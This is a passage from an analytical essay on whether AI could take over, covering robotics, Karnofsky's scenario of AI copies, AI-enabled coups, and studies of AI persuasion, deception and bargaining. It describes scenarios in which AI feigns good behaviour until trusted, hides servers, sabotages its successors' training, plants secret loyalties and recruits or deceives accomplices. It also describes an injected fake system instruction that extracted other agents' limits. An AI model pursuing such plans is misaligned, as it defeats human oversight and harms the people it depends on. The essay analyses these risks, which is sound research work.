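Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when machines could replace the tens of millions of people an AI would otherwise need. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

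Cotra and Lee differ partly over what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Cotra says factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of them a year, and she suspects that their main problem is the AI that controls them. If she is right, better software would make many existing robots useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also a long way behind human ones. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force to pick something up without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades while repairing itself, so a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor would be a poor replacement for a person.

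Lee's caution comes from reporting on earlier robots. Six years before the interview, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs and thin profits slowed their spread. He expects machines to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, because hiring someone to carry parts to a fixed robot costs less than building a robot that can walk.

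An AI that had already taken power would care less about cost, so Lee's examples may overstate how long it would have to wait. His point about repairs still applies, because a robot workforce would shrink if it wore out faster than it could rebuild itself. How much this matters depends on how many robots the AI needs. As Lee says, an AI that needed only a thousand could manage with robots that broke every week.

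Cotra has two answers to the problem of unwritten knowledge. She expects companies to train AI on what the Taiwanese technicians do, because automating scarce skills is profitable, and she argues that a sufficiently clever AI could read the textbooks and work out the rest by trial and error. Something like the first is already happening in plumbing and heating. Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* describes a laboratory that does repairs for free and records the work with wearable sensors to train robots. Plumbing differs greatly from chipmaking, but the example shows that companies will pay to capture skills nobody has written down.

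Cotra also thinks AI might bypass ordinary robots. A superintelligent system could direct people in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Even on this route to independence, AI would need the cooperation of human laboratory workers at first.

### Hundreds of millions of AI workers

Karnofsky's argument replaces superhuman skill with numbers. His estimate that a company could run several hundred million copies of the first human-level AI comes from a simple division in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He supposes that training the system takes 10^30 calculations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The computation used in training would then be enough for

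10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

of running time. That is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies working for a year each. The world has roughly 5 billion people of working age, so the copies would amount to about 6% of that. Both inputs are rough guesses from an older forecast, but the argument can survive a large error. If each copy took ten times as much computation, there would still be 30 million of them, and they could earn money to rent more hardware.

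The copies are vulnerable at first because people could shut down the few places where most of the servers are. In Karnofsky's scenario, they therefore behave well while companies put them to work across the economy, and they look for an "AI headquarters", his term for a property where they can run servers without interference. A human ally could rent it, so that on paper it belonged to a person. Without an ally, the AIs might hide their activity on a company's own servers or pose as a customer, since nobody has to appear in person to rent computing time. The AIs at the headquarters would make money, expand it, and develop weapons until attacking it no longer looked worthwhile, as is often the case with a small country. AIs elsewhere would then join them.

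This plan might need only a few knowing accomplices, or none, and they could be people who are easy to win over. But it would depend on many more people through ordinary trade, because the headquarters would need electricity and replacement chips from them, at least until it had its own robots and factories. This dependence is tolerable while the headquarters looks like a normal business. Once its neighbours recognised it as a hostile power, they could stop selling to it, which is the blockade Fodor had in mind. Karnofsky's numbers strongly support the claim that AIs could match human society at mental work without being cleverer than people, but the copies would still depend, at least at first, on the people who maintain their servers.

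The essay also assumes that the AIs all cooperate, and by 2025 Karnofsky saw this as the main difficulty for a takeover. He told 80,000 Hours that many of the obstacles would probably come from coordination between AIs at different companies. He thought people would be in serious trouble if nearly all of those AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

Karnofsky's suggested strategy for an early AI was to "do absolutely nothing". If it was helpful and honest for long enough, people would put it in charge of more and more, and by the time it acted they would have handed over most of what it needed. He thought a bioweapon would be one of its worst options, because it would alarm everyone without giving the AI control of anything. But the AI can't wait indefinitely, because the company will replace it with a newer model that may not share its aims. Karnofsky worried most that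 it would use the time to interfere with the training of its successors.

In this version, people's cooperation matters more than ever, but they give it because the AI is useful. Karnofsky was unimpressed by the idea that an AI could "mind-hack" strangers, and thought research ability was the capability to watch. He argued that humans rule over other animals because they invent things, and he found it hard to imagine a takeover by AIs that couldn't match a good human research team. He thought the AIs of mid-2025 couldn't. He described a future with AIs that could match people mind for mind, and were also cheaper, faster and more numerous, as "a very scary world". Someone can therefore agree with the sceptics about persuasion and still think a takeover is possible.

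### Coups without soldiers

Soldiers and officials can stop a coup just by refusing to take part. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's report on AI-enabled coups describes three ways AI could remove this check. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty that would stay hidden while other organisations, including the armed forces, adopted them. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it for planning, hacking and weapons development, which would give the group the equivalent of a huge staff that nobody else could hire.

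If a military put an AI with its own hidden aims in charge of its drones, that AI would be in much the same position as one secretly loyal to a general. It would not have to convince any soldiers, because the army would already have replaced them with drones.

People could still refuse, but they would have to do it earlier. Somebody has to order the machines, test them, approve them and connect them to weapons. To these people it would look like an ordinary purchase, perhaps years before anything goes wrong, and they would have much less reason to object than a soldier ordered to fire on a crowd. But they would have time to inspect the system and could insist that no single person controls it. The argument also depends on the military handing over enough of its force. A few hundred armed drones could kill a lot of people without being able to hold a country against the rest of its army.

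### Gaining power and keeping it

Soldiers and officials matter most when someone seizes power, but keeping power also takes miners, electricians and chip technicians. Machines may replace these groups at very different times. An AI might be able to take control with automated weapons long before robots could run a mine in Chile, and it would then still need tens of millions of human workers.

An AI that still needed human labour would have a strong reason to keep people alive, fed and at work, so takeover could become possible well before extinction did. The AI could get a great deal of work out of people even if they hated it. They could in principle bring it down by refusing to work, but a power-station crew that walked out would also cut off the local hospital and their own homes, and a large enough strike would be hard to organise if the AI read everyone's messages.

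The workers' position would weaken as machines took over more physical jobs. Cotra and Lee discuss a halfway stage in which the AI has all the expertise and people wear cameras and earpieces that tell them what to do. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he expects it would take tens of millions of people and hopes they wouldn't put up with it. Cotra asks whether only thousands might be enough. In that case, she argues, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could supply all the labour an AI needs.

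People's leverage over an AI depends on their skills as well as on how many of them it needs. Chip engineers with knowledge that nobody else has could bargain hard, since losing even a few of them might stop production. People following instructions through an earpiece could not, even if the AI needed just as many of them, because it could replace any of them with anyone else willing to wear one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes more generally in *Import AI 462* (2026) that progress towards self-sustaining AI is also a measure of how much leverage people are losing.

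That leverage may not decline steadily. If Lee is right that the last few per cent of each job is the hardest to automate, AI companies could for many years need far fewer people per chip but build so many more chips that the total number of workers hardly falls. Cotra proposes mapping the whole supply chain to record which tasks people still do and how many people those tasks take. Such a map would show whether this was happening.

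## How persuasive ability has grown with newer models

An AI that needs people's help has to win some of them over, and premise 3 is that its social ability is too weak for this. Researchers have measured persuasion more thoroughly than any other part of social ability. In 2024, they found AI about as persuasive as people. By 2026, it was more persuasive than champion debaters, at least in typed conversations with paid volunteers.

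### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade people that Britain should build more nuclear power stations. They recruit 2,000 people online and ask how strongly each agrees, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person to talk to either a chatbot that argues for nuclear power or one that discusses an unrelated subject. Afterwards everyone answers the question again. If the group that heard the arguments for nuclear power averages 62 and the other group averages 52, the chatbot has shifted opinion by 10 percentage points.

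Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the conversation, so a large difference at the end almost certainly comes from the conversation. The comparison group matters because people's answers can change for other reasons, such as having thought about the question for longer. Asking people for their views before the conversation makes the estimate more precise, although some researchers skip this step.

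A shift of 10 points doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides. The size of a shift also depends on the topic, since people are easier to persuade on questions they have hardly considered. Shifts from different experiments are therefore only roughly comparable.

### Single messages in 2024

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) was an early large test of whether bigger models are more persuasive. Twenty-four models wrote 720 messages of about 150 to 250 words on ten American political issues. Then 25,982 American adults each read a single message by a model, a single message by a human researcher or no message, and then gave their opinion.

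A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points. Larger models did better, but with sharply diminishing returns. The effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of a model's parameter count (its number of adjustable values). Going from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion would therefore add about 2.9 points, as would going from 70 billion to 700 billion. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the best models of the time, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human researchers.

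The team then looked for what the larger models were doing better. They found that a message's persuasiveness was predicted by whether it was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the side the model had been given. Small models often failed at this, and once the researchers controlled for it, the effect of model size was not statistically significant. Length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, and moral and emotional language did not reliably predict persuasiveness. Since the best models already had perfect scores for coherence and staying on topic, Hackenburg and colleagues expected the persuasiveness of single messages to level off soon.

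The experiment was good evidence about single messages from models not trained to persuade. It didn't test whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it can answer objections, or when its developers train it on what persuades people.

### What conversation, training and prompts add

Some of the same researchers tested both in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* published in December 2025. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models argued about 707 political issues in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The team included staff of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

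GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive in conversation.

Models trained with more computation were still slightly more persuasive, by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points. If the same trend continued, doubling that effect through scale alone would take about 25 million times as much computation.

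Post-training, which shapes a model's behavior after its main training on text, improved persuasiveness with less computation than scaling up. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points, although the two are thought to be the same size. The researchers would expect a smaller gain from a hundredfold increase in computation.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. Using 56,283 earlier conversations, they built a second model that predicted how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This made the open models they tested 2.3 points more persuasive. It raised a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, making it about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the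 most persuasive earlier conversations had no reliable effect. Choosing between drafts added only 0.6 points to the leading companies' models, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to make much difference.

So someone with modest hardware could train a persuasive chatbot, without the safeguards that a leading company might add.

The instructions given to the model mattered too. Telling it to use facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Some methods from research on human persuasion, including reframing an argument to fit the listener's moral values, did worse than that simple instruction. Giving the model information about the listener, such as their existing views, age and party, added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one.

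These results suggested that people were responding to the amount of information. Across the eight sets of instructions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points. With only eight sets, the estimated correlation of 0.76 was very uncertain, with a range from 0.05 to 0.99. But the training methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them produce more claims that looked factual.

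The most persuasive methods also made the models less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but telling the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model that keeps producing more facts may eventually run out of reliable ones. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the falsehoods don't seem to have been what persuaded people.

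The researchers estimate that combining the most effective methods would produce a shift of 15.9 points. A model that combined them made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of those claims were inaccurate.

### Early comparisons with people

The 2025 experiments compared AI conversations with AI messages, so they don't show how persuasive a person would have been. Other research from the period had mixed results. Linch cites a 2024 test by Anthropic in which Claude 3 was roughly as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combines seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and finds that people and AI were about equally persuasive on average.

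The results of the seven studies behind that average varied a lot. According to Tadepalli, most of the variation came from differences in the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. An average that combines old models writing single messages with newer ones holding conversations is a poor guide to what the newer ones can do.

A second weakness of many early comparisons is that the human persuaders had little reason to try hard. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by comparing models with people who had a financial incentive to persuade. The models were still more persuasive in some conditions.

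Another objection is that people in experiments may change their minds only because they don't care about the topic. Tadepalli describes a study in Nature that partly addresses this. AI models talked to voters before the 2024–25 national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and shifted their views several times as much as a typical political advertisement does. Conversations with GPT-4 had also weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. But a conversation should be more persuasive than an advertisement, which can't answer anyone's doubts. Neither result shows how AI compares with people who are very good at persuasion.

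### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tried to give human persuaders the best possible chance against AI. The paper, released in June 2026 and revised that November, reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant gave their view on a British policy question, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI without being told which, and gave their view again. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

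Fifty-six of the human persuaders were elite debaters. Each had reached at least the semifinals of a leading international contest, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which issues to argue, had three weeks' notice, and were paid for about eight hours of research each. The 87 selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers in each of these groups could win up to £1,000.

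| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in views (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, using a coaching tool | 9.7 |
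| AI | 6 models | Instructions to lead with information | About 13 |

The AI beat every group and, as far as the researchers could tell, every individual. The highest estimated score for any one person was 9.9 points, about 4 points below the AI. The researchers had adjusted extreme scores towards the group's average, since someone with only a couple of dozen conversations might just have been lucky. Without that adjustment, a few people appeared to beat the AI, but fewer than chance alone would produce.

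Coaching helped the debaters only slightly, if at all. The researchers invited them back and gave them a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. It let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and see what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance. The AI was still 4.1 points ahead of them in this second experiment.

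AI is already better than the people tested at changing strangers' views on a policy in a short typed conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than their debaters, and so might a friend the listener already trusts. The canvassers also had to type, so they lost whatever advantage they get from being seen and heard.

### Why the AI won

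The debaters wrote replies of 54 words on average and took 95 seconds over each. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI restricted to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7.

The AI was about as persuasive per word as a coached elite debater. It was more persuasive overall because its replies could be five times as long as the debater's without keeping anyone waiting.

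The unrestricted AI gave more information than the restricted one, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation compared with about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Human persuaders who made more claims also tended to be more persuasive.

The restricted version doesn't prove that the claims were what persuaded people, because the restriction changed several things at once. People got less text, fewer facts and a wait of a minute and a half before every reply, and some may have been bored. They rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but also 6 or 7 points lower for how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well understood they felt. The number of claims was more closely related to persuasion than the number of words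 was, which favours the information explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

Some of the experiment's rules may also have slowed people down. Nobody could copy and paste, and the human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for an answer. These rules stopped them from using AI-written text, but a campaign worker who could paste from a file of prepared answers might close part of the gap.

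It also isn't clear why a large number of claims is persuasive. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular listener cares about. Listeners might also take the number itself as a sign that the case is strong, as with the fundraiser's forty facts, in which case the AI would be bypassing their judgment.

Some of the evidence supports this. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing errors. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how much of what the partner said was false.

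The follow-up survey is weak evidence against the idea that the AI was more persuasive merely because it overwhelmed people. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments gave their views, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. If people had given in to the AI only because they had no time to think, its effect should have faded faster than the human one. Instead, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect. The evidence is weak because both remaining effects were small and uncertain.

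The fading would matter little to a plan that needs someone to act once, such as by running one batch this afternoon, but a lot to a plan that needs someone to stay loyal.

### Pennies for charity

The fourth experiment tested whether people could be persuaded to do something, which is harder than changing their answer on a scale. Eighteen canvassers from the same firm competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. The firm had already collected £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

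People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the comparison group, about three times the 6.6 pence increase among people who talked to a canvasser. The AI got more people to donate, and those who donated gave more.

Linch objects that the paper substantially overstates this result, because the donations were fractions of a pound and may be weak evidence of how people donate in real life. The complaint is fair, because the firm's donors had given about £36 each of their own money over the years, while the participants were deciding what to do with a pound they had just received. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about an earlier test that used a £20 bonus.

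The result still rules out the idea that AI changes only what people say, because participants gave up real money. The canvassers were asking people to give up the same amount. But the result doesn't show that the AI would keep its lead if helping meant breaking a rule or risking a job. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the behaviour they measured as low-stakes, and list higher stakes among the things that still need testing. They also found no detectable effect on giving from either the AI or the canvassers when they offered people another £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

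The explanation for the AI's success may be different here too. Earlier research had found that information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action than at changing their views, so the team told the AI to focus on what a donation would achieve, such as how it would help a child. Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven kinds of appeal the researchers asked about, with the largest gap in helping people make a specific plan to give. Nobody tested a slower, briefer AI in this experiment, so it is unknown whether the AI would have lost its lead over the canvassers as it did over the debaters.

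### Reading people

Besides arguing well, an AI looking for accomplices would need to work out who might help, a social skill that doesn't require persuading anyone. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of research with more than 80,000 participants on a wider range of abilities. In one test, a model plays a game in which it tries to guess hidden personal facts. AISI has run this test on 35 models dating from mid-2024 to late 2026.

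An AI's ability to learn about someone may be more useful for choosing whom to approach than for tailoring arguments, since information about a listener was found to add less than a point to an AI's persuasiveness. In the invented recruiting example, choosing targets well reduced the chance of being reported far more than doubling the AI's persuasiveness did. But an AI that guesses a stranger has debts still doesn't know whether he would break the law to pay them, and a wrong guess about that could end the plan.

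Deception is a separate skill, and Anna Gausen, an AISI researcher, reported in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025) that AI systems had beaten people at it. Deception could matter more than debating skill for recruiting accomplices, since an unwitting accomplice needs only a believable story about the job.

### What has improved

The sizes of the effects suggest that persuasive ability rose more slowly from 2024 to 2026 than the results against humans would indicate, which went from a draw with human researchers to a clear win over world champions. GPT-4o produced a shift of 11.8 points in early 2025, and the six models in the 2026 experiments averaged about 13. One of the six was GPT-4o itself, which was two years old by the time the last experiment finished. The experiments used different issues, instructions and comparison groups, so the true improvement could be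 larger or smaller.

Much of the apparent leap therefore came from changing the test. In 2024 the models and the human researchers each wrote a single short message, so the AI could not benefit from its speed. The later experiments let the models hold conversations and told them to use the approach that had worked best. Newer models seem somewhat better, and Hackenburg and colleagues chose Opus 4.6 for the charity experiment because it had consistently performed best. But the 2024 models probably already had some of this ability, which nobody had yet measured properly.

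The amount of relevant information a model can supply in a few minutes has clearly grown. In early 2025, GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims in a conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. By the 2026 experiments, the average was about 37.

Adding more claims can't keep increasing persuasion at the same rate. The restricted AI made 12 claims and was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one, which made 37. If the whole difference is due to the claims, each doubling of their number adds about 2.6 points, so the next 2.6 points would take 74 claims. The person being persuaded has to read them all, and six replies of 294 words already take a typical reader about seven minutes, half of the conversation.

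An advantage in supplying information is more useful for persuading a voter with little stake in a policy than for persuading a technician to run an unexplained batch of chemicals. Most of the true and relevant facts give the technician reasons to refuse. The AI would have to leave those out or invent more favorable ones, and the technician knows more about his own laboratory than a survey volunteer knows about housing policy.

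## How well AI systems bargain and negotiate

A technician with good reasons to refuse an unexplained batch might run it anyway for $5,000. He can still think the job is odd, as long as the money is worth more to him than the trouble. An AI that can trade for help may therefore succeed with people it could never persuade. Its results against human debaters and canvassers are weak evidence of how well it would bargain.

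### Dividing the gains from a sale

Suppose a seller will accept $60 or more for a bicycle and a buyer will pay up to $100. These limits are their reservation prices, the worst prices at which each would still trade. The $40 between them is the bargaining surplus, the total the pair gain by trading. The price determines how they split it. At $90, the seller gains $90 − $60 = $30 and the buyer gains $100 − $90 = $10, so the seller takes 30 ÷ 40 = 75% of the surplus.

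People's reservation prices depend on their alternatives to the deal. If someone else offers the seller $80 for the bicycle, she has no reason to accept less, so the first buyer can't get it for $65 however well he talks.

When a deal covers several issues, negotiators can increase the total surplus. A job candidate who badly wants to live near her parents can accept a lower salary in exchange for a job near them, and if the employer doesn't care where she works, both come out ahead. Researchers therefore distinguish creating surplus from claiming a share of it.

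Most experiments score negotiators by their share of the surplus, which is the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. This is often the wrong measure for a takeover plan. An AI with $1 million and one technician to hire loses little by paying the most he could ask for instead of the least he would accept. But if he wouldn't do the work at any price, there is no surplus to split, and the AI would have to persuade or deceive him into changing his mind, or find someone else. Skill at claiming surplus matters more to an AI that has to spread a small budget over many purchases, or that deals with people who are trying to cheat it.

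### Cicero

AI had an early success at negotiating with people in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make private deals that they can break. In November 2022, Meta announced Cicero, which combined a language model with a separate program for planning moves. In 40 anonymous online games against 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice their average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

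Meta tried to make Cicero honest by training it to send messages that matched its planned moves, but Peter Park and colleagues later described a game in which it promised to defend England while arranging with Germany to attack England. It is also unclear how much of Cicero's success came from negotiating. In 2024, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen more games and found that it usually beat people through better strategy but was still poor at persuading and deceiving them.

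Cicero could only play Diplomacy, but later general-purpose models can bargain over a house or a crate of drinks after reading a page of instructions.

### Current models against people

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business students negotiated by text with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. In one exercise, the students were selling a property to GPT-5, and only the price was negotiable. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average in the 68 sessions used for the main analysis. GPT-5 was always the buyer, so some of its lead may have come from its role.

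The other exercise was a negotiation over a job offer with several terms. This time the researchers assigned the roles at random, and the students had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation. GPT-5 took 46.2% of the surplus in 40 sessions. The difference from an even split could be due to chance. Both exercises ended in a deal about 92% of the time.

GPT-5 did better at creating surplus. In a similar job negotiation, pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96% of the largest possible surplus, compared with 87% for pairs of students. But each GPT-5 agent was negotiating with a copy of itself, which is probably easier than negotiating with a stranger.

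In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), groups of people and groups of AI models gained about the same amount when they played the same trading games. According to the review *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), the models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. Cautious offers would suit an AI that cares more about getting help than about getting good terms.

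People may treat an AI differently from a person when bargaining. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment with 78 participants in Osaka, in which two players divided 100 points. A player who rejected an offer made a counteroffer, but each delay greatly reduced the points' value. People's opening offers averaged 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to GPT-5.4.

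People were about equally likely to accept an offer of less than half from a person (85%) and from the AI (86%). Acceptance rose to 98% when the AI's earnings could go towards another participant's pay. An AI that bargains for a company or a human partner might therefore get better terms than one that appears to be acting for itself.

GPT-5.4 did not bargain ruthlessly. It opened with an offer of 40 points in nearly every game, although a partner who cared only about points should have accepted 16. It also rejected 41 opening offers, and in 40 cases its counteroffer would have left it worse off than accepting, because of the points lost to delay. Most people who rejected an offer also made counteroffers that would have left them worse off, which economists usually interpret as accepting a loss to punish unfairness. GPT-5.4 may just have been imitating them.

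Fu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chen and Huang in which people playing retailers bargained with AI suppliers. The results mostly resembled those of bargaining between people. The AI got higher prices when the retailers carried the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

Current evidence puts AI roughly level with trained people at bargaining, with an advantage in some settings. That evidence comes from short, low-stakes sessions with GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which are well behind the best models of December 2026. The Osaka participants earned about 2,300 yen each, roughly $15. Companies including Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI to negotiate with real suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). But *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) describes the first such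 systems as handling non-critical purchases. Comparable evidence is missing for deals that could end someone's career or send them to prison, and for relationships that last years.

### When one side has the better agent

Many more experiments have AI agents negotiate with each other. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real products, including phones, cars and houses. The baseline was a negotiation between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time. Replacing the seller with a weaker model lowered the price by 7 to 14%, while replacing the buyer with one raised it by only 1 to 2%. In a separate test of six Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones got better terms as both buyers and sellers.

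Some of the weaker agents ignored their instructions. The smallest Qwen model in the main experiment went over its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that spent $900 on an iPhone for a buyer who had set a $500 limit. Other agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, then agreed to pay more than the list price.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how AI agents of unequal ability trade real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then agents traded for them without consulting them again. In two of the four runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees then exchanged the goods as agreed in one of the Opus-only runs, in which the agents made 186 deals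 worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were substantial, since the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65 to the same buyer who paid Haiku $38 for it.

The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was the fair midpoint. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. The survey showed them the results of all four runs, but each run had given them a different bundle of items, which would have hidden a price difference of a few dollars.

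The evidence that better models bargain better is less consistent when the models are closer in capability. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found that more capable models created more value in 9,840 supply-chain negotiations among nine models. But *LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four models and found no improvement in the better models, which tended to stay near the edge of the range of possible deals while people adapted. In *PieArena*, pairs of the newer GPT-5.2 created slightly less surplus than pairs of GPT-5.

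Training a model to bargain seems to help much more than making it generally smarter. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained as a buyer with rewards for good deals. It took 84% of the surplus in the deals it closed, compared with 44% for GPT-5.4. Fodor had doubted that reinforcement learning suited social skills, but it clearly worked for bargaining in this case.

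However, the trained model bargained with simulated sellers, and people may be harder to beat. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) warns that AI agents sometimes get low prices through unusual moves that would probably stall a negotiation with a human.

An AI may also know what someone wants without making good use of it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) told agents what the other side valued. The agents understood this early and accurately, but it didn't reliably get them better terms. They conceded on things the other side cared about without asking for enough in return, and the opening offers largely decided the outcome. Similarly, in Project Deal, Opus opened at $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65, while Haiku opened at $40 and got $35.

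### Warmth, dominance and trickery

The largest experiment on how an AI agent should negotiate is a competition run by researchers at MIT. They invited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for AI negotiators, then had the agents negotiate with one another 180,098 times over furniture, rental contracts and jobs (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*). The agents all ran on the same model, so differences between them came from the instructions.

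The researchers scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness). Warm agents earned fewer points per deal than colder agents but did better overall because they reached more deals. For example, a warm agent that earned 10 points per deal and reached a deal 90% of the time would average 9 points, while a cold agent that earned 12 points per deal and reached one 70% of the time would average 8.4. Dominant agents got better terms but ended up with no deal more often.

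One entrant told an agent to use "ruthless tactics", and other agents often walked away from it. An entry called Therapist 2.0 did well by building rapport and then using what it learned to get as much as it could. This combination would be useful for recruiting, since someone who rejects an approach can report it. But Project Deal found no significant benefit from telling agents to be aggressive in its market, where the choice of model mattered much more.

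Another successful entry, Inject+Voss, got its opponents to reveal their limits. It sent them what looked like a system instruction asking for their opening, middle and final offers, and assured them that it wouldn't see the answers. Then it held out for the best terms they had revealed. This worked on AI agents, but a person would probably question the request. The agents it exploited gave it very low satisfaction scores, so they noticed that something had gone badly, unlike the employees in Project Deal.

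### Running a shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office in mid-2025. The shop lost money at first because of discounts and other errors, according to IntuitionLabs. Customers had talked Claude into many of the discounts.

That December, Wall Street Journal reporters and Anthropic's testers tried a newer setup in which one agent ran a kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the kiosk agent ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, which ruined the business. An AI can therefore bargain competently in a structured exercise and still lose badly to people who can keep talking to it and make up any story.

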